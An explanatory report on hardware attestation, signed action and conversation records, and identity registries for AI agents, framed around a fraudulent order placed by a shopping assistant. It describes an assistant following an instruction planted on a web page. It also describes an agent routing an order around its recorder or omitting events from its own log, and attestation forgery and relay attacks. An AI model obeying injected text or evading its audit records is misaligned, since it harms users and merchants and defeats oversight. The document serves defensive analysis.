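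The test also showed that Veraison's standard procedure for TPM quotes checked the signature and the registers but never compared the nonce in the quote with the one it had sent. An old quote could therefore have passed, although Sokolov didn't submit one in this test. His own much simpler checking program had caught this problem in the first experiment. He notes that the procedure is a reference example maintained by volunteers and that the test involved no production service. To fix the problem, the verifier only has to extract the nonce from the quote and reject the quote if the nonce is wrong. But a merchant who relied on the verifier's acceptance would not have known that the check was missing.

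In the second test, the key that signed the action records wasn't tied to the TPM, so the test couldn't show which program held the key. It also couldn't show that the recorded outcome was true. As Sokolov points out, even a real TPM would prove only that somebody supplied a certain hash. Software can hash "the customer approved this purchase" even if the customer didn't approve it.

In the draft's payment example, a person signs a mandate that lets an agent pay one named supplier up to a fixed amount before a certain date. The action record contains hashes of the mandate, the payment instruction and the payment service's response. The relying party, which decides whether to accept the action, checks that the mandate covers the supplier and amount, and that nobody has used the action number before. If somebody attaches the wrong mandate, the payment fails as unauthorized even if the hardware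 evidence passes. In the merchant's case, the cardholder never agreed to the purchase, so checking the mandate might have stopped the order even though every measurement was correct.

### Why nobody can rerun the order

An investigator usually can't test a record by giving the same model the same input and checking whether it places the same order, because language models normally sample each token at random from a list of likely ones.

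If a reply has 100 tokens and each had a 90% chance of being chosen, the chance that a second run produces the same reply is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A different reply on the second run therefore doesn't show that the record is false. Sokolov concludes that his method can show that an outcome was bound to a particular attested state, but not that the model would produce the same outcome again from the same input.

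To make a run repeatable, the machine would have to measure the decoding settings and the state of the random number generator when the reply began. A seed, the number that starts the generator, is enough only if the software resets the generator in a known way before each reply.

Rounding can still change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep many more digits, but they add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order may vary. A tiny difference can change which token the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice. The investigator would need access to the weights and would also have to reproduce the whole calculation in the same order.

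### What a TRACE record contains

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, introduced *TRACE* (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) in June 2026 with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. TRACE is a format for hardware-backed records of agents. Each record is a single signed token in the EAT format, and anyone can check it without contacting the company that issued it. Version 0.1 supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100.

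| Part of the record | What the example contains |
|---|---|
| Subject | A SPIFFE name ending in "payments-processor/prod" |
| Model | The provider (Anthropic), the model's name and version, and a hash of its weights |
| Runtime | The type of hardware (AMD SEV-SNP) and a measurement of the software |
| Policy | A hash of the agent's rules, their version, and a note that the system enforced them |
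| Data class | "Confidential" |
| Tool transcript | A hash, and a count of three tool calls |
| Build provenance | Details of how the software was built |
| Appraisal | The verifier's name and its result, "affirming" |
| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public registry |
| Public key | A key for checking that whoever presents the record holds the matching secret key |

The merchant could learn a good deal from the record about the kind of agent that placed the order, but the record would be less useful for identifying the particular copy. The subject is a service name that all thousand copies might share, and the example has no field for a session, a user or a parent agent. The merchant could tell the copies apart only by public key, and only if the deployer gave each copy its own.

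The tool calls appear in the record only as a hash and a count. The merchant would learn that the agent made three calls, but would need the full transcript from the deployer to see whether one of them was the order. The hash would then show whether anyone had changed the transcript since the system signed the record.

The hash of the weights is odd, because the example uses a Claude model and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. A company that uses Claude through an API can't calculate this hash and would need Anthropic to supply it.

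*cMCP* is the reference software for producing these records. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent sends its tool calls to cMCP, which runs inside a TEE and checks each call against a written policy. It allows the call, blocks it or removes part of it, and then signs a record of what happened. The attestation includes a hash of the policy, so a verifier can confirm that nobody replaced the approved version. The foundation adds that this evidence reduces the number of parties one has to trust, but not to zero.

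On August 25, 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE and that the foundation would oversee it independently of any one vendor. The foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many companies use TRACE. The foundation also said that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work. According to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), the foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

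Infosecurity Magazine quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that general use of TRACE would let people limit what agents may do and "prove what they actually did." The claims in the project's documentation are narrower. Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, reports that TRACE doesn't protect a TEE against attacks that exploit side effects such as timing, and doesn't record the model's internal reasoning. Mboizi adds that a record can't prove an agent's decisions were correct, safe or legal.

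### Recording the whole conversation

An investigator would learn more about why the assistant placed the order from the conversation itself. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes a common format for recording such conversations. A record covers one session and lists its events in order. Each event is a message, a tool call, a tool result, reasoning, or a system event such as a change of permissions.

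| | TRACE example | Conversation record |
|---|---|---|
| Session | No field | A session ID, which every record must have |
| Tool calls | A hash and a count | The name of each tool and the arguments the agent gave it |
| Messages and reasoning | Not included | Included where available |
| Model | Name, version and hash of the weights | Name and provider |
| Hardware evidence | Included | Not required, though the record can form part of attestation evidence |

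An investigator could see from the conversation record that the assistant read a web page, found an instruction to use a saved card, and then placed the order. But the model's name is only text, and the format doesn't require proof that the named model was running. The two kinds of record could be used together. For example, Sokolov's draft allows an action record to contain a hash of a conversation record.

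The format keeps branches in one session with one session ID, whereas Chan and colleagues would give them separate IDs. Each message can record its parent, so when a user regenerates a reply, both versions can appear as children of the same message. The February 2026 version has no standard field that links a sub-agent's session to the session that created it, although developers may add their own fields.

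An agent's reasoning may be unavailable too. Some agents don't reveal it, and some model providers encrypt it, so an investigator would need the provider's help to read it. Even visible reasoning may differ from what produced the agent's actions, according to the draft.

Each record can carry a short summary outside the signed part, with the session ID, the agent's vendor and the start time. The summary makes records easier to search, but somebody could alter it without invalidating the signature, so a careful investigator would compare it with the signed part.

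Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, based on their survey of security and AI rules. That would help the merchant, since a cardholder may not notice a fraudulent charge for weeks.

No single format has become standard yet. On August 19, 2026, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposed an IETF format with required fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and the outcome. Birkholz and colleagues published a revised draft of a different format on August 31.

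### What a signed record leaves out

Birkholz and colleagues stress that a valid signature doesn't show that a record's contents are true, because changes made before signing leave no trace. An agent that controls its own recording can omit or invent events. The draft therefore has a separate field for the program that made the recording, so an investigator can judge whether it was independent of the agent. The times in a record are also the signer's own claims.

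A deployer might say that a thief stole its signing key and forged the record. The signature can't disprove this, because a record forged with the stolen key would also have a valid signature. An independent log showing when the record arrived would help, particularly if the deployer reported the theft only after the merchant complained.

Developers often link records in a chain, where each record contains the hash of the one before. If somebody changes the second of five records, the third no longer matches it, but the first three still match if somebody deletes the last two. Sokolov notes this limit, and also that a chain alone doesn't stop a deployer from showing different versions to different people. Another IETF draft addresses the second problem by requiring a public log that guarantees everyone the same version. TRACE's count of tool calls would reveal a call missing from the end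 of a transcript, as long as it was deleted after signing.

The larger gap is that the record omits any action that never reached the recorder. Khare, who develops a recording tool called AgentTrace, explains that software placed between an agent and its tools captures only the requests that pass through it. Suppose the shopping assistant normally sends its tool calls through cMCP but can also run programs. It could write a short program that places an order directly on the merchant's website. The record would still be intact, correctly signed and backed by genuine hardware, but it would omit the order. A deployer can block network connections that bypass the recorder, but the merchant can rely on this only if the attestation also covers the blocking rule.

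The merchant is better off with a signature on the order itself than with a record that the deployer keeps. If an attested key validly signed the order, the merchant can connect it to one copy of the agent without asking the deployer. If the order is unsigned, the deployer may produce a record that looks complete but doesn't include it, and the merchant can't tell whether the agent never placed the order or placed it by another route.

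## How an attested identity can be forged or borrowed

A fraudster who wants the merchant to trust a fake shopping assistant has four ways around attestation: forging a quote, passing on a genuine quote from another machine, reusing an old quote, and stealing a real assistant's signing key.

Reusing an old quote is the easiest of these to stop. A fresh nonce prevents it if the merchant's side supplies the nonce. In the IETF draft *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, Sardar (2026) warns that a machine that picks its own nonce can prepare a quote in advance and present it after its software has changed. The verifier also has to compare the nonce in the quote with the one it sent. Sokolov found this step missing from Veraison's standard TPM procedure.

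### Forged quotes

Anyone who obtains a machine's attestation key can sign whatever measurements they like. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that let someone with physical access to a server extract secrets from its protected memory. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, according to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025).

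On Intel machines, the first two attacks worked against third-generation Xeon processors. Intel acknowledges that the third also affects the fourth and fifth generations and the Xeon 6 (*TEE.fail*, 2025). On Intel's SGX and TDX, an attacker can get the attestation key itself (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026). The TEE.fail researchers used such a key to sign a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. SC Media reports that stolen keys could also undermine the confidential mode of NVIDIA's GPUs.

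Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) puts physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP, as does *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD's response to the Battering RAM researchers. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from December 2025 for a different flaw that also needs physical access.

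### Who gets the blame

Suppose the fraudster buys a server, extracts its attestation key and forges a quote with the measurements of the deployer's ordinary assistant. The merchant's verifier finds a valid signature, the right nonce and the measurements of an approved program, so the merchant ships the goods. When the cardholder complains, the merchant accuses the deployer, whose assistant had nothing to do with the order.

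The forger can't choose the Chip ID in the quote. As Sakurai points out, the chip maker's certificate ties each attestation key to the Chip ID of the machine it came from, so quotes signed with a key from the forger's server carry that server's ID. The deployer could clear itself by showing that the chip was never its own, as long as somebody keeps a trustworthy list of the deployer's chips.

Even a good list fails if an attacker had the machine before its current owner did. *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question Elod posted on Intel's support forum, raises this problem for second-hand processors. An attacker could extract a key months or years before the chip reaches its next owner and use it later. The forged quotes would then point to a machine in an innocent company's rack. A guilty company could also falsely claim that its key had been stolen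 this way.

### Quotes borrowed from another machine

In a *relay attack*, a fraudster's agent passes off another machine's genuine quote as its own. When the merchant sends a nonce, the agent forwards it to a machine running the genuine assistant and returns that machine's quote. The quote is accurate, but it describes a different machine from the one placing the order, which makes this a form of instance spoofing that uses hardware evidence. The merchant can block it by accepting only orders signed with the key named in the quote, since the fraudster doesn't have that key.

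A *diversion attack* redirects a connection meant for one company's machine to a compromised machine elsewhere. Sardar notes that the attacker needs the attestation key of only one machine, anywhere in the world.

Customers are at risk as well as merchants. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, describe an attacker who reads a user's request and passes it on to the genuine service. The user notices nothing because the answer is right. The service's identity and its attestation may both be valid, but they belong to different computers. A fraudster who did this to a shopping assistant could collect its customers' card details, which would explain how the card in the merchant's case was used without its owner's consent.

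Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI, uses attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker who extracts a temporary key from the server could impersonate the attested service. Extracting the key requires physical access or an attack that exploits leaks from the processor. When the entry appeared in March 2026, there was no patch or complete workaround.

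The underlying weakness was that the evidence authenticated a key but not the connection. Sardar recommends attesting after the connection opens and putting a value derived from that connection into the quote. A quote from another connection would then contain the wrong value. Sardar knows of no attack on this method, although work on a formal proof of its security was still under way in April 2026.

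### Stolen keys

A thief gains more from a stolen key the longer it remains useful. Gu and colleagues sort designs by whether they tie attestation to a long-lived key, renew the tie periodically, or create a new tie for each session. In some designs, one long-lived key both identifies the service and anchors its attestation, so a thief who copies the key can impersonate the service on ordinary equipment.

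TLSLatch attests that the server's key for the current connection came from inside the protected machine, and it holds back the user's data until the check succeeds. In its developers' tests, it completed 1 KB requests in 56.9% to 65.5% less time than a system that wraps the whole connection in a second encrypted tunnel.

Session keys limit the damage from a theft, but the merchant needs a record linking the agent's session keys to recognize it when it returns. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a public registry for the attestation keys of virtual TPMs, which are software versions of a TPM that a host provides to its virtual machines. A verifier could detect a cloned identity by searching the registry for duplicates. A similar registry for agents might reveal a stolen key if the thief registered it again, but not if the thief only used it.

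### Vouching for the machine

The 2025 attacks all need physical access to the server, so the merchant would like to know who guards it. An ordinary quote doesn't include that information. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an online post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, a TDX quote from a server at the hosting company OVH looks exactly like one from a server in an attacker's garage.

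Several organizations have proposed or released ways to fill this gap. *Proof of Cloud* is both a general term for evidence that a machine is in a known provider's data centre and the name of an alliance of companies.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Whom the merchant trusts besides the chip maker | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider keys | A particular cloud company's machine signed the report | The cloud company | AMD SEV-SNP |
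| Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine belongs to a named owner | Whoever signed the endorsement | Intel SGX and TDX |
| TEE Anchor | An organization has registered the machine as its own | That organization | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Google's provenance check | The machine is a Google host running a particular virtual machine | Google | Intel TDX |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Alliance members have verified where the machine is | The members who approve entries | Intel and AMD |
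| Data Center Execution Assurance | The virtual machine shares a computer with a TPM that the provider has certified | The provider, for physical security and honest certificates | Intel TDX so far |

AMD can replace a processor's usual signing key with a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which it derives from a secret seed it keeps for each registered cloud company. The company loads the key into a machine, and the key's certificate then ties the machine's reports to that company. Sakurai reads AMD's documentation as reserving these keys for cloud providers, so a bank or a deployer with its own servers probably couldn't get one. The merchant is also still exposed to a dishonest employee inside the cloud company's data centre.

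**Intel's ownership endorsements.** A Platform Ownership Endorsement names a machine's owner, and the verifier compares the Platform Instance Identity in it with the one in the quote. Intel has published tools for creating and checking these endorsements. The signer can be a different company from the owner, and Bronk and colleagues say that the verifier should report both names so that the merchant can decide whether the relationship is acceptable. Their specification doesn't establish which signers deserve trust, so the merchant has to decide that separately.

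An endorsement also gives no information about the software that hosts the virtual machine. Rezabek and colleagues warn that a malicious provider or insider could spy on protected programs by running an altered hypervisor on endorsed hardware. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach add that a dishonest data centre could carry an endorsed machine out of the building, and the machine would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its records.

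**TEE Anchor.** Sakurai, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, published a similar scheme in September 2026 that works across chip makers. It has four steps:

1. The organization checks a machine's attestation evidence and reads its Chip ID.
2. It signs a certificate containing that Chip ID and the type of TEE.
3. When an order arrives, the merchant's verifier carries out ordinary attestation.
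4. The verifier checks the organization's certificate and compares its Chip ID with the one in the attestation evidence.

A fraudster who forges quotes with a key from a server at home fails the fourth step, because the chip maker's certificate for that key contains the wrong Chip ID. The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on TDX, adding 36% to a local attestation check of roughly 14 milliseconds. On SGX, where Microsoft's online service did the ordinary check, the extra check took about 5.5 milliseconds and added 4.5%. The AMD and Arm checks finished in under 10 milliseconds, although the Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

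TEE Anchor assumes that the organization keeps attackers away from its machines and buys them from honest suppliers. An attacker who extracts a key from a registered machine can forge quotes that pass every step. Sakurai also argues that the scheme reduces relay attacks on attested TLS, assuming that keys leak only through physical attacks. This assumption seems optimistic, since the vulnerability entry for Cocos AI lists other ways to extract the key. A matching Chip ID doesn't prove that the order came from the machine in the quote, so the merchant still needs a quote tied to the connection or to the key that signed the order.

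Google already offers a comparable check for its own cloud. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a tool that takes the processor's ID from the quote's certificate and looks it up in a public registry of Google's host machines. The registry entry gives the machine's location and the date Google last issued its attestation certificates. The tool also checks a hash in the quote that covers the customer's project number, the zone and the virtual machine's ID.

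The project number could be especially useful to an investigator because Google should be able to connect it to a customer account. However, the "instance" in Google's documentation is a virtual machine, not a single agent. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, has added the check to its verification software but would prefer Intel's endorsements, which any hosting company can adopt.

Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance verify where a machine is and record its hardware ID in a shared registry. The alliance is for cases where the owner can't or won't sign an endorsement, or where nobody would believe the endorsement. zkVerify (2025), a member, says that several members must sign each entry, so no group can change the registry alone. Sakurai notes that additions need a majority vote and that the evidence can include an in-person visit or a tamper-evident radio tag.

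This spreads trust across several organizations, but inspecting processors one at a time is slow. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reported that only the first of three planned levels, human witnesses, was in operation. The third would monitor machines continuously, and without it somebody could move a server the day after the inspection.

**Data Center Execution Assurance.** Rezabek and colleagues designed DCEA to check the machine's host software as well as its location. It combines the quote from the confidential virtual machine with evidence from a TPM that the cloud company has certified. On a server that a customer rents whole and manages itself, the process works like this:

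1. The processor measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM as they start, and records the results in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match an approved state. The physical TPM signs a statement about that key.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its own quote.
4. The verifier checks both quotes, their nonces, the hash and the cloud company's certificate for the physical TPM.

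A fraudster could run the virtual machine at home and borrow TPM evidence from a rented cloud server. Comparing measurements wouldn't reveal this if both servers ran identical software, so the hash in step 3 and the key restriction in step 2 have to link the two pieces of evidence. Under the assumptions of the researchers' proof, an attacker who controls all the host software but can't touch the hardware cannot fake the location.

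The guarantee is weaker for ordinary cloud customers. Their provider runs both the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, so the merchant has to trust the provider to run them honestly. Several virtual machines on one host may also share a TPM certificate chain, which makes a cloned identity harder to spot. AMD's processors lack the registers the method needs to record measurements after start-up. The TPM is another component that can fail, and it is slow. Sakurai cites the DCEA researchers' figures of about 300 milliseconds for a quote from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical TPM.

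Intel's endorsements could complement DCEA. The endorsement would identify a machine's owner, and DCEA would show whether the machine was running approved host software.

### When the owner wants to deceive

These methods make the most sense when the company guarding the machine has no stake in what the agent does. A cloud company that attacked its own servers would risk far more in lost business than it could gain from one fraudulent order. A large data centre also has guards, biometric locks and cameras. An insider remains a danger because TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes once somebody has access, but they would have to bring in equipment, attach it to a live server and leave unnoticed.

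A fraudster can still rent space in such a data centre, but can't easily forge a quote there, so the evidence should accurately show what software the fraudster is running. The merchant can then refuse a program it doesn't recognise. The cloud company's endorsement makes the measurements more believable, but it isn't evidence that the tenant is honest.

An operator who owns the server is much better placed to forge an attestation because it has physical access to the hardware. Suppose the deployer runs its assistant on its own machines and has quietly removed a rule that required the cardholder's approval. With enough time, it could extract the attestation key and forge quotes showing that the rule was still there.

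The deployer could even use TEE Anchor to endorse its own machines. Every certificate would be valid, but the deployer would be vouching for itself. A signature from an unknown company therefore adds little assurance, and a merchant that accepts endorsements needs a list of organizations it trusts to guard hardware.

Some blockchain networks faced this problem because they had let anyone who could produce a valid quote join. The WireTap researchers advised them to require further permission. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks already had additional entry controls or added them. The same policy would protect a merchant, but it would also turn away honest people who run agents on their own computers.

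Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an independent certifier could vouch for privately owned machines if they had tamper-evident cases and kept records of intrusions. A more ambitious approach is to build chips that resist tampering by their owners. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working towards open hardware that includes a signing circuit based on a PUF. Developing that circuit alone is a four-year research programme, so the merchant can't count on it soon.

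### Withdrawing trust

When researchers find a flaw in security software or firmware, the chip maker can release an update. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes how operators install the new components and relying parties then use attestation to check for them. The merchant can refuse machines that are out of date. But no update can repair the weakness behind the 2025 memory attacks, which is in the processor's memory encryption, so an attacker may still have stolen the key from a fully updated server.

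The merchant then has to stop trusting individual machines. Somebody must report the compromise to the chip maker and wait for it to revoke the machine's certificate. Sakurai argues that the organization that owns the machine can act faster, so TEE Anchor lets each organization publish its own revocation list. Checking the list added less than a millisecond. The list helps only if the organization has noticed the theft, which may be difficult when forged quotes look genuine. The merchant also needs a recent copy of the list.

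Intel's ownership endorsements have no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. Each one expires, by default after five years in Intel's tool, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. An issuer can revoke a signing certificate, but this cancels every endorsement signed with it. If a provider had signed 10,000 endorsements with one certificate and a single machine was compromised, revoking the certificate would mean replacing the other 9,999. The draft therefore suggests using separate certificates for different fleets, customers or batches.

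The owner can also use a factory reset to replace the ID that the endorsement names. This works well when the owner sells a server, because the new owner's quotes no longer match the old endorsement. It helps less if someone steals the signing key, because the thief could apparently keep signing with it and presenting the old endorsement until the endorsement expired or Intel revoked the key's certificate. Sakurai suggests resetting machines when they first enter service, to clear information that an earlier holder might misuse.

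Revoking a key also doesn't show who placed the earlier orders. If the merchant learns in June that a thief had copied a server's attestation key, a quote from April could have come from the server or from the thief. An investigator who can't date the theft has to treat all of that machine's quotes as doubtful, including those that would have cleared an honest deployer. They would then need evidence the thief couldn't have produced with the key, such as the cloud company's network logs or the payment company's records.

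## Who issues agent identities and who checks them

Before the merchant can make use of a valid quote, several other organizations have to do their part.

| Job | Who could do it | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Register identities | A public registry or the deployer | The merchant sees an unfamiliar key and can't tell whose it is |
| Publish expected measurements | The company that built the agent's software | The merchant can't tell the approved assistant from an altered one |
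| Run verifiers | A cloud company, a specialist service or the merchant | The quote goes unchecked |
| Withdraw identities | The owner, the issuer or the registry | A stolen key keeps working |

Chip makers, cloud companies and software developers already do parts of the last three jobs. Registration is the least settled, because no registry covers agents across the whole internet.

### A registry modelled on domain names

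The most detailed proposal, *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), describes a single worldwide registry for agents, robots and other autonomous machines. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that the IETF has not adopted as a standard. Drake has a commercial interest in the idea because he runs 1id.com, which enrols agents and issues them credentials. He also runs an email service and a chat platform that accept those credentials.

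Drake borrows the structure of the domain name system. A *governance authority* sets the rules and decides which chip makers' certificates count, much as ICANN oversees domain names. One *registry operator* keeps the master database, as Verisign does for .com. Competing *registrars* deal with the agents directly, as GoDaddy does with people who want a web address. The merchant would be a relying party and decide for itself what each agent may do.

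To enrol an agent on a computer with a TPM, the registrar and the registry operator would go through these steps:

1. The registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for the TPM's *endorsement key*, a permanent key that identifies the chip.
2. The registrar sends a challenge that only that TPM can answer. The answer shows that the TPM also created the agent's signing key.
3. The registrar hashes the endorsement key to get a fingerprint of the device.
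4. The registry operator searches the database for the fingerprint and refuses the enrolment if it belongs to another identity.
5. Otherwise the operator gives the agent a permanent identifier and reserves the fingerprint for good.

The identifier is a random string of 20 consonants. Drake made it ugly so that nobody would register identities in bulk and sell the attractive ones. Registrars can charge for readable names, which are a separate service.

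When the agent places an order, it presents a credential from its registrar that lasts about five minutes, and signs the order with its enrolled key. The merchant looks up the registrar responsible for the agent, checks that this registrar issued the credential, and then checks the agent's signature, so someone who stole only the credential couldn't use it.

Agents without a TPM can enrol too, at one of four other *trust tiers*.

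| Tier | Where the key is | Does each identity need its own physical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A physical TPM | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security token | Yes |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor, such as Apple's Secure Enclave | No |
| Virtual | A virtual TPM or a cloud company's key service | No |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

The tier describes only the key, not the agent's model, software or behaviour. As Drake wrote in the May version of the draft, an agent with a software key and years of good behaviour deserves more trust than a newcomer with a TPM.

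### What a fake identity costs

In a *Sybil attack*, one person pretends to be many. A fraudster whom the merchant has blocked might return under a new name, or run hundreds of agents that vouch for one another. Ordinary keys don't prevent this, because a computer can generate thousands of them in seconds.

Drake requires a separate device for each identity in the top two tiers. The May version claimed that this made large-scale identity fraud "economically infeasible". The October version drops that phrase and makes only the more defensible claim that creating these identities requires physical devices instead of software operations.

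Whether the cost deters anybody depends on what an identity is worth. Suppose a security token costs $30 and the merchant blocks each identity after one fraud. If a fraudster used each identity to steal $500 of goods, the token would cost only 6% of the proceeds. But if the fraudster sold fake reviews at $1 each, they would have to post more than 30 from each identity to make a profit. The rule should therefore work better against spam and fake reviews than against valuable frauds like the one the merchant suffered.

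A fraudster may be able to rent a device instead of buying one. Some cloud companies rent out whole servers, and a customer with direct access to a server's TPM could enrol it. If an hour's rent were $3, an identity would cost a tenth as much as one from a token. Each server could supply only one identity, so the fraudster would need a different server for each, but a large cloud company has many.

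Renting also lets the next customer recreate the agent's signing key and sign as that agent, because the TPM derives the key from a permanent secret. Drake tells owners to disable the key or retire the identity before they give up a device, but a fraudster has no reason to do so. An honest customer who rents the server next could then have to choose between an identity with a record of fraud and a lower trust tier. If the merchant later complained about an order, investigators would need the cloud company's rental records to know which customer had the server at the time.

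Hijacked computers are even cheaper. Drake accepts that malicious software on a genuine machine may be able to use the protected key and act as that machine's agent. Someone who controlled thousands of infected PCs might get thousands of identities without paying for any hardware.

The price of a new identity also depends on the chip manufacturers. A TPM can replace its permanent secret, which gives it a new endorsement key. The registry would treat that key as a new device only if the manufacturer certified it, and Drake sets no limit on how often a manufacturer may certify new keys.

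**Virtual TPMs.** A cloud company can create as many virtual TPMs as it likes, and a customer gets another one by starting another virtual machine. Drake therefore does not claim that identities in the virtual tier are scarce. The registry rejects keys that are already enrolled, but this does little to stop someone from enrolling again with a new key.

As a result, an assistant in a confidential virtual machine would probably belong in the enclave or virtual tier even though its software and weights are measured, while a fraudster's laptop could reach the sovereign tier with no check on its software. The merchant would need both an attestation quote to learn what was running and a scarce identity to limit how many times the same person could come back.

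A server's TPM normally supports one sovereign identity, even if the server runs hundreds of agents. A deployer with a thousand assistants on ten servers could get ten identities from the servers' TPMs and would need 990 security tokens for the rest. Letting all the assistants share one identity would be much simpler. Drake's design allows this because an identity belongs to an "independently accountable actor" rather than to each running instance.

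If the assistants shared an identity, the merchant could trace an order to the deployer's fleet but would still need the instance keys described earlier to identify the copy that placed it. One advantage of a shared identity is that if a fraudster ran a thousand agents under it, the merchant could block them all at once.

### When a registrar is dishonest

All of this assumes that registrars check the hardware properly. A dishonest registrar could invent device fingerprints and present software keys as TPMs. The central database would detect a repeated fingerprint but not an invented one, so Drake admits that it "does not bound the damage from a dishonest Registrar". The merchant therefore has to decide which registrars to trust, and might consider their audits, their past incidents and whether they are under the jurisdiction of a court it can use.

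A registrar can also harm an honest owner by reserving their device for someone else's key, by mistake or on purpose. The reservation is permanent, so the owner can never enrol that device.

The governance authority can revoke a bad registrar's accreditation. That registrar's credentials then stop counting for every agent it served, including honest ones, until each agent moves to another registrar. Only the agent itself can retire an individual identity. Drake's May version also let the governance authority retire an identity based on fabricated evidence, but the October version removed this power.

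The registry issues agent identities but cannot cancel them, and in April Drake compared it to "a birth certificate office, not a police department." This limit makes sense because an authority that could cancel any agent's identity might abuse that power or be forced by a government to use it. A merchant can still block an agent that defrauded it, but other merchants have to learn about the fraud from another source. Drake leaves the job of warning them to independent reputation services.

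### Identities without special hardware

Other proposals do not rely on hardware. The *Agent Identity Protocol* (Singla, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, combines *decentralized identifiers* with signed chains of delegation. A decentralized identifier is a name that leads to a document listing its holder's public keys, and the holder proves control of the name by signing with a matching secret key. Together, the identifiers and chains could show the merchant that a cardholder had authorized an assistant, which had in turn authorized a sub-agent.

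Singla aims to do this without centralized identity providers, although the June version still includes a registration procedure and a registry. The scheme would work on any computer, but its keys are as easy to create and copy as any other software keys.

A third group of proposals relies on web addresses. AgentLair (2026), a vendor's blog, describes a draft by authors at GoDaddy, Cisco and other organizations that ties an agent to an internet domain, gives each version of the agent its own certificates, and records changes in a public log. This could help the merchant considerably if the domain belonged to a well-known company. But a fraudster could register a new domain for a few dollars, so the check would reveal little about the owner of an unfamiliar one.

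A draft under discussion in the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group defines a "Signature Agent Card", which an agent's operator publishes to state the agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. A merchant can use the card to find the right key but has to decide for itself whether to believe the operator's own description of the agent.

### Checking the approved build in software

Software can also check an agent's configuration. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026), released in November, describes a system in which each organization issues certificates to its own agents. Organizations that want to work together exchange public keys in advance, and none has authority over the others. An agent's credential can include its approved model, its list of tools and a hash of its system prompt. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running,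 and the receiving organization compares this report with the credential.

The researchers tested their checks in a simulation of university offices, using 14 kinds of attack and five language models. They ran most attacks 75 times, and a panel of five models voted on whether each attempt had been stopped. Four of the five judges were also among the models being tested, so a model could grade its own attempts. With every check switched on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. For the 11 kinds of attack run at every stage, it rose from 40% to 80%.

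| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing its system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool with a poisoned version | 79% | 100% |
| Resubmitting a transaction | 15% | 75% |
| Hiding instructions in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |

The checks added about 174 microseconds per request, and the agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as before (92%, compared with 91%). The most useful result is in the first row. Only a direct check of the model caught a substitution, because a substituted model behaves normally.

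The simulation has important limits. Its five models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old by late 2026, and newer ones might refuse more of the attacks without help. The simulation also ran as one program, and its checks examined the agent receiving a request. The merchant needs to check the agent *sending* the request. The released software lets an organization do this, but the results don't come from that software.

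The more basic problem is that the report comes from the computer running the agent, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host can falsify it. The merchant would find out if an honest deployer's staff changed the system prompt by mistake, but a fraudster who owned the computer could report the approved prompt while running a different one. Nguyen and Husain suggest adding hardware attestation, which addresses this gap, but they haven't built it.

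The merchant would also have to decide whose certificates to accept. A shop that sells to the public receives orders from agents whose deployers it has never dealt with, so it can't exchange keys with them beforehand, as two universities could.

### What is running and what is still a draft

Companies already use hardware attestation commercially to check whole machines. Identity systems for agents are much less mature.

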